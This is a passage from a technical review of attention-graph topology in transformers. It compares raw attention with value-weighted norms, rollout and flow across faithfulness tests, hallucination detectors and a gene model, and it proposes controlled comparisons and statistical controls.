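With this correction, raw attention and Value Zeroing almost tied on sufficiency in the two smaller models, at 0.493 and 0.495 in one and 0.461 and 0.463 in the other. The two methods differed more on other results. The deletion score in the table measures how readily the predicted class changes as top-ranked tokens are removed, and higher is better for all scores in the table.

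| Model and test | Raw attention | Value Zeroing | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, deletion | 0.276 | 0.286 | 0.231 |
| Mistral-7B, deletion | 0.302 | 0.283 | 0.238 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, corrected sufficiency | 0.619 | 0.593 | 0.510 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, corrected comprehensiveness | 0.416 | 0.378 | 0.377 |

The ranking of the methods changes with the model, and Value Zeroing barely beats random scores on comprehensiveness. Value Zeroing also takes 45 seconds per film review with Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 0.3 seconds for raw attention.

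Huang and Chan also repeated the corrected tests with the attention weights fixed at their original values, so that removing a token removed its content without redirecting attention. Several methods then consistently beat raw attention. Huang and Chan conclude that some words receive attention without much affecting the output, which is the weakness of raw attention that value-weighted norms are meant to correct.

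*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) reports that attention-based methods often get low or negative sufficiency scores on decoder-only models. But it uses Soft-NC and Soft-NS, so part of the gap could come from how many words each method keeps. In *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), a new method beats last-layer attention, average attention and rollout on Llama-3.1-8B.

Rollout does especially badly in *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026), which tests models of gene activity by masking the top-ranked genes. In three comparisons, rollout scored 0.017, −0.002 and 0.885, while a method that passes relevance backwards from the output scored 1.283, 0.945 and 5.140.

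Rollout may do poorly partly because it averages the heads. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) treats each head's raw weights as a separate feature and uses deletion experiments to learn how much each head should count. This approach performed as well as methods that need many deletions for every text, although plain averages of attention had proved unreliable. Raw weights can therefore contain enough information to predict the effects of deletion if the heads are kept separate.

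### One row is not a graph

A barcode depends on the order of edges throughout the matrix, but most of these tests score only one row. For a 128-token text, that row contains 127 of the 16,256 off-diagonal entries in BERT's attention matrix. Some tests are even coarser. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) deletes whole sentences from prompts, so its test can't rank the tokens within a sentence.

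Suppose two candidate matrices for a causal head with tokens A, B, C and D have the same last row, with weights of 0.5 from D to A, 0.3 to B and 0.1 to C.

| | B to A | C to A | C to B | Finite H0 bars | Loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.5 | none |
| Matrix 2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.7 to 0.9 |

Any test based on D's row gives both matrices the same score, although one graph is a star and the other contains a ring.

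Even testing every row separately wouldn't check the order of edges from different rows. Layer normalisation can change that order, since it divides each row's contributions by a different number. Tests of rollout are slightly more informative because the rollout matrix's last row depends on many rows in the layers below, but they still don't check the order of edges in the final matrix.

Modarressi and colleagues compared whole single-layer matrices with gradients between the vectors entering and leaving a layer. They found that the version with only the first normalisation matched the gradients much less well than GlobEnc did. Comparing whole matrices is closer to what a topological study needs, but this comparison includes the diagonal. Because the residual connection makes diagonal entries large, two matrices could correlate strongly even if their off-diagonal entries, the only ones in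 the graph, were ranked quite differently.

The tested matrices also differ from those in most topological studies, which analyse heads one at a time. GlobEnc, ALTI and Value Zeroing each produce one matrix per layer, and most of the tests then combine the layers. Value Zeroing could be adapted to single heads by zeroing a value vector in one head at a time. For a 128-token text in BERT-base, this would take 128 × 144 = 18,432 single-layer computations, about as much work as 1,536 runs of the whole model.

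## What happened when studies swapped the matrix, and how to test topology directly

The most direct test of whether the choice of matrix matters would be to run one topological pipeline on several matrices and compare the barcodes. No published study appears to have done this with value-weighted norms, attention rollout or attention flow. The nearest evidence comes from studies that computed barcodes from another attention-based matrix, or that swapped the matrix but measured something simpler than a barcode.

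### Barcodes and spectra from altered matrices

Khan, in *The Geometrical and Topological Signature of Transformers*, computes barcodes for GPT-2 and GPT-2-medium from diffusion distances instead of 1 minus the attention weight. Such distances usually compare where random walks from two tokens end up. Loops became shorter-lived in later layers, while a coarse pattern of components remained. Repeated averaging makes walks from different tokens more alike, as it does the rows of a rollout matrix, so the shorter loop lifetimes may come partly from the distance rather than the model. Barcodes of the raw weights in the same layers would help settle this, but Khan mentions no such comparison in the abstract.

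Viganò, Melzi and Ovsjanikov (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of Attention*, come closer to a controlled swap, although they study singular values instead of barcodes. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix passes on each of several independent patterns. If all n tokens attend only to the first, the largest squared singular value is n and the others are zero, so the matrix looks very active even though every token receives the same vector. To correct this, they reweight the matrix so that its largest singular value is always 1. In the heads of LLaMA-3.1-8B, the uncorrected measures depended visibly on the strength of the sink. The corrected measure depended on it less and better indicated how many dimensions the head's output spanned.

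Their correction divides each weight aᵢⱼ by the square root of the total attention that token j receives. Dahlem and colleagues use the same column normalisation, which turned the star in the five-token example into a chain. Reweighting can therefore change both kinds of measure. However, this correction uses only attention weights, so it doesn't show what effect value vectors would have.

Barcodes of raw weights have a similar limitation when a sink is strong enough to force a star-shaped graph. Viganò and colleagues' check against the head's output would also be useful for barcodes, because it tests a summary of the whole matrix instead of one row.

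### Norms and hallucinated spans

*Hallucination Detection using Multi-View Attention Features* (Ogasa and Arase, 2025) compared raw weights with value-weighted norms, as defined by Kobayashi and colleagues. Its detector marks which words of a text are hallucinated. For each token and head, it measures the average attention the token receives, how widely that attention is spread over the tokens it comes from, and how widely the token's own attention is spread. A small transformer then labels each token.

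They tested it on RAGTruth, a set of answers, summaries and descriptions of businesses written by six language models. They ran the finished texts through Llama-3-8B or Qwen2.5-7B to get the attention matrices, so the matrices describe how a second model processes a hallucination, not how the original model generated it. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged tokens that are hallucinated) and recall (the share of hallucinated tokens that are flagged).

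| Model and matrix | Question answering | Business descriptions | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, raw | 56.3 | 55.3 | 42.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, norms | 55.6 | 55.2 | 44.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, raw | 50.6 | 55.2 | 41.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, norms | 48.7 | 55.4 | 39.9 |

Ogasa and Arase conclude from the Llama results that norms work better for summaries, and describe the Qwen results as consistent with this. But on Qwen the raw weights did better, by almost as much as norms did on Llama. Each setting has only one score, so differences of one or two points could easily be due to chance.

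Detectors with similar F1 scores can also make quite different predictions. On question answering with Llama, the raw and norm versions had F1 scores within a point of each other, but the raw version had a precision of 47.7% and a recall of 68.7%, compared with 57.4% and 54.0% for the norm version. The test set had 6,263 hallucinated tokens, so the raw version must have flagged about 9,000 tokens and the norm version about 5,900.

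When the detector used only the average attention received, raw weights led on question answering, with an F1 of 54.6 to 45.9. However, the precision and recall reported for raw weights imply an F1 of 50.4, so the true gap may be smaller.

These results are weak evidence about barcodes. The detector uses only attention between tokens of the output text, which leaves out the marker at the start of the prompt, usually the strongest sink. Among the other tokens, value vectors tend to have similar lengths, at least in the models that Mudarisov and colleagues measured, so value weighting probably had little to change. A topological study that kept the opening marker could find a much larger effect. The average attention a token receives is also a column average, which value weighting only multiplies by the length of that token's value vector. Unlike a barcode, this average doesn't depend on which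 edges enter the filtration first.

### Rollout and averaged attention

Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez (2025), in *The Map of Misbelief*, tried attention rollout in a hallucination detector called RAUQ. RAUQ gives each generated token t a confidence cₜ, which combines the model's probability for the token, pₜ, with the confidence in the token before it:

cₜ = αpₜ + (1 − α)aₜcₜ₋₁

Here aₜ is the attention from token t to the previous token, and α is a constant between 0 and 1. The original method takes aₜ from the head in each layer that attends most to previous tokens. Hajji and colleagues replaced this with either the average over all heads or the rollout weight. The head average is a useful comparison because rollout both averages heads and multiplies attention matrices across layers, and comparing the two separates the effects of these steps.

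On all datasets combined, the AUCs of rollout and the head average differed by at most 0.0016 in each of six models. Both beat the single head by 0.004 to 0.008 in five of the models and did slightly worse in Gemma-2-9B. Any gain from rollout over the original single-head method therefore came from averaging the heads rather than from tracing attention through the layers. On questions about contradictory passages, Qwen-2.5-7B scored 0.709 with the single head, 0.696 with the head average and 0.685 with rollout.

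Another version replaces aₜ with the average attention from token t to all earlier tokens, including the prompt. This average contains almost no information about the attention pattern. Each row sums to one, so the average equals 1 minus the token's attention to itself, all divided by the number of earlier tokens. After 100 tokens, it is at most 0.01 whichever matrix is used, so the confidence is close to αpₜ.

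The detector's score for a layer is the average of −log cₜ over the answer. If the first token's confidence is just its probability, an answer of T tokens has a score of approximately:

−(1/T) Σₜ log pₜ + (1 − 1/T) log(1/α)

The first term is the logarithm of perplexity, which measures how low a probability the model assigned to its own words. The second depends only on the length of the answer. With α = 0.5, it adds nothing to a one-word answer and 0.62 to a ten-token answer. This could explain part of the advantage over perplexity (0.722 to 0.504 on the contradictory passages, with attention from the selected head). Controlling for answer length would have tested this.

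Hajji and colleagues show that one detector barely changes when rollout replaces averaged attention. The detector's main version uses only the weight between each token and the one before it, so the rest of the matrix could change completely without affecting the score. A barcode might be much more sensitive to such changes.

### Similar outputs in a gene model

The largest reported gap between raw attention and a value-based alternative comes from biology. Geneformer is a transformer that processes a cell's pattern of gene activity, with genes as tokens. In *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability*, Kendiukhov (2026) tested whether Geneformer's attention can predict which other genes change when researchers suppress one gene, and whether it recovers regulatory links from a curated database.

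| Score for a pair of genes | AUC, genes that change | AUC, known links |
|---|---|---|
| Value-weighted similarity, best layer | 0.587 | 0.606 |
| Raw attention, best layer | 0.787 | 0.718 |
| Correlation of the two genes' activity | 0.706 | 0.638 |

In the main part of the study, raw attention's best score is only 0.743 on nearly the same set of suppressed genes, so the first gap may be smaller than it looks, though raw attention would still be well ahead.

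However, Kendiukhov's value-weighted score differs from the value-weighted norm. It is the cosine of the angle between a head's outputs for two genes, which measures whether the genes receive similar mixtures of information. If genes A and B both attend only to C, their outputs are identical and the cosine is 1, even though the raw weight and the norm between A and B are both 0. If A attends only to B, and B attends only to C, the norm from B to A can be large while the cosine is near zero. Kendiukhov makes the same distinction when explaining the poor result.

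A barcode of these cosines would describe clusters of tokens with similar inputs rather than the routes between tokens, so the comparison can't show how true norms would perform. Using true norms would multiply each column of Geneformer's attention matrix by one number per gene, which could work better than raw attention if those numbers were useful.

The variance of a gene's activity predicted which genes would change with an AUC of 0.887, without a transformer or any information about the suppressed gene. A combination of features of individual genes reached 0.895 in the main analysis, and adding raw attention lowered this by 0.0004. Attention seems to have predicted the outcome largely because it was higher for genes that change often, whatever the cause.

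### When the less faithful matrix predicts better

Gene variance is an extreme case of a good predictor that isn't faithful to the model, since calculating it doesn't involve the model. A language model's attention can also predict hallucinations indirectly. If long answers are more often wrong and one head attends differently in long answers, that head's weights will help a detector even if its output doesn't affect any later layer. A more faithful matrix would give such a head less weight and could lower the detector's accuracy.

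Raw weights can also be useful because they include attention that transfers little information, such as the sink weights that SinkProbe uses. Norms can lose this signal after rescaling, and rollout loses the differences between heads.

A detector can use more than one matrix. In *Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection*, Frasca, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2025) build a graph whose edges contain the raw weights from all heads and whose nodes can contain the model's internal vectors. They train a neural network on this graph and report that the vectors may help with hallucinations that don't concern the supplied context. With both inputs, such a network could learn something like value weighting, but its accuracy wouldn't show which matrix gives the better barcode.

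### A direct test

A direct test could start with the grammar classifier of Cherniavskii and colleagues, which uses BERT's bidirectional attention, and the hallucination detector of Bazarova and colleagues, which uses the causally masked attention of decoder-only models. A model with a built-in sink logit would also be useful, because value weighting should usually change its graphs less than those of the other models.

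The texts, tokens, heads, symmetrisation, treatment of triangles and rescaling method should be the same for every matrix. Rescaling should use one constant per head and matrix, calculated from the training texts. Norms should be compared with raw weights head by head. Rollout and flow have one matrix per layer, so they should be compared with the head-averaged attention that Samaga and colleagues use. Comparing rollout with individual heads would mix the effects of averaging heads and multiplying layers. Flow is slow to compute, but many sentences in the grammar test are short enough to make it feasible.

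The norms need care in recent models because several heads share value vectors. In Llama-3-8B, 32 heads share 8 sets of value vectors, so the four heads in each group have identical value-vector norms unless the analyst computes them after applying the output matrix.

| What to compare | Measure | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Spanning trees | share of edges that both trees contain | 2/n for two random trees on n tokens |
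| Bar lengths | correlation, across texts, of each head's mean H0 bar | the same correlation after shuffling texts of equal length |
| Loops | number and total length of H1 bars above a minimum length chosen in advance | the same measures with shuffled value norms |
| Head rankings | number of heads in both top tens | the overlap between two halves of the labelled texts, using raw weights both times |
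| Held-out accuracy | difference between classifiers on the same texts | a margin chosen in advance |

A random spanning tree on n tokens contains any given edge with probability 2/n, so two random trees on 128 tokens would share only about two of their 127 edges by chance. In the five-token example, the raw and norm trees share one edge out of four, slightly fewer than the 1.6 expected by chance. If edges tie, the analyst should break ties in the same order for every matrix, because otherwise two identical matrices could give different trees.

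Head rankings need a different baseline, which is how many top-ten heads raw weights share between two halves of the labelled texts. If the top tens from two matrices share four of BERT's 144 heads, that is well above the average of 0.7 expected by chance. Four is the most that a comparison of matrices could reasonably achieve if the two halves also share only four, but it is a poor result if they share nine.

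### Controls

Shuffling the value norms among the tokens of each text keeps the same set of norms but assigns them to the wrong tokens. If the shuffled norms change the barcodes and the accuracy in the same way as the real ones, the changes don't depend on which tokens have small norms. A stricter version keeps the sink's norm in place and shuffles the rest. If this gives the same results as the real norms, the sink accounts for nearly all of the difference.

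Another way to isolate the sink's effect is to delete the sink from every matrix and repeat the analysis. If the raw and value-weighted barcodes differ when the sink is included but agree once it is deleted, they differ only because of that token. It's better not to rescale the rows after the deletion, since this could reorder the edges.

An untrained copy of the model shows what the architecture and the text produce without learning. This matters most for rollout, whose weight can drift to the first token without any training. The untrained copy also provides a control for text length. Untrained models usually spread attention almost evenly, so in a causal head token i gives about 1/i to itself and to each earlier token. The finite H0 bars then have lengths 1 − 1/i for i from 2 to n, and their mean is 0.79 for a text of 10 tokens and 0.96 for one of 100. The mean bar length can therefore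 separate short texts from long ones even when the attention has no pattern, although it seems less sensitive to text length than the sum.

The classifiers should therefore have text length as a feature from the start, and the main question is what barcodes add to it. They should also have the plain attention statistics that AlMarri used, calculated separately for each matrix. Otherwise, a gain from norms could be mistaken for a gain from topology. Suppose the AUCs were as follows:

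| Features | Raw weights | Norms |
|---|---|---|
| Length and plain statistics | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| The same, with barcodes | 0.81 | 0.85 |

Norms raise the AUC by 0.04 in both rows, while barcodes add only 0.01 with either matrix. If a study reported only the bottom row, readers might credit the improvement to better topology.

Plain statistics, including some with topological names, can be strong competitors to topological features. Jalilifard and colleagues detect hallucinations using the "outgoingness" of a pair of tokens, which is the total attention that the two tokens give to others. Each row of the attention matrix sums to one, so if the graph keeps every edge, outgoingness is 2 minus the two tokens' attention to themselves.

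Topological features can still capture changes that simple statistics miss. *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (2026) compares barcodes of a model's internal vectors with the vectors' average position, variance and average distance during training. All the measures changed quickly at first, then the simple ones settled while the H1 barcodes kept changing. The same comparison would be informative for attention graphs, although this paper used clouds of vectors.

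*Before Attention Sinks Form* (2026) includes another useful control. Its classifier, which combines attention and spectral features, has an average precision of 0.916. Shuffling the spectral features among prompts, within each model and layer, reduced this to 0.852 on average, and none of the 1,000 shuffles exceeded 0.893. The spectral features must therefore have contained information about individual prompts. A topological study could shuffle barcode features among texts of the same length and leave everything else unchanged.

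Controls also differ in how much structure they preserve. *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026) describes the choice of such controls as one of its most consequential decisions. Its weakest control shuffles gene features, while a stricter one rewires a network but keeps each gene's number of connections. A similar control for an attention matrix could repeatedly pick two rows and two columns, then move a small weight between the four entries so that all row and column totals stay the same. If barcodes predict the labels just as well after many such moves, they are probably measuring how much attention each token receives, not the pattern of connections.

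### What would count as survival

When a study describes the shape of the raw attention graph, a different matrix can only challenge the further claim that this shape reflects what the head passes on. The claim that a head forms a star around the separator survives if the norm tree is also a star around the separator in most texts. Ruscio and colleagues scored how close attention graphs were to a perfect star, and the same score would show partial changes. If the claim is that human text concentrates more weight on the spanning tree than machine-written text, the difference must have the same sign under both matrices in texts of equal length, and its confidence interval must exclude zero. Shared edges wouldn't be enough, because this claim is about edge weights.

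A claim about what particular heads do holds up if the analysis picks out largely the same heads with both matrices, allowing for noise in the ranking, and if switching those heads off affects the relevant behaviour more than switching off random heads from the same layers. Measuring that effect doesn't depend on any matrix, so researchers can also use it to choose between two matrices that favour different heads.

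Kendiukhov's results show why it is necessary. Switching off the 50 Geneformer heads that best recovered known regulatory links lowered the AUC for predicting which genes respond from 0.704 to 0.701, while switching off 20 random heads lowered it to 0.697. These differences are tiny, and the score came from the attention matrix rather than the model's predictions. A language study should therefore measure the model's output directly, for instance by recording how often it still prefers the grammatical sentence in a pair. It should also check, as Kendiukhov did, that switching off the heads changes the model's internal vectors.

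A classifier's accuracy counts as preserved across matrices if the whole confidence interval for the difference in accuracy lies within the chosen margin, such as 0.02, on texts not used for training or choosing heads. As AlMarri points out, an interval that contains zero doesn't establish that two methods are equivalent.

This needs more data than the usual grammar test provides. AlMarri's comparison of H0 features with attention statistics had an interval of about ±0.07 with 497 sentences. Narrowing it to ±0.02 would take roughly 6,000 sentences, about 12 times as many, although fewer might be enough if the classifiers for the two matrices make similar mistakes. BLiMP's 67,000 sentence pairs would be more than sufficient for a test of grammatical preference.

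The classifier's success supports a topological conclusion only if the barcodes also improve on length and plain statistics under both matrices. If they do so only with raw weights, the topological part of the result depends on the choice of matrix, even if overall accuracy hardly changes.
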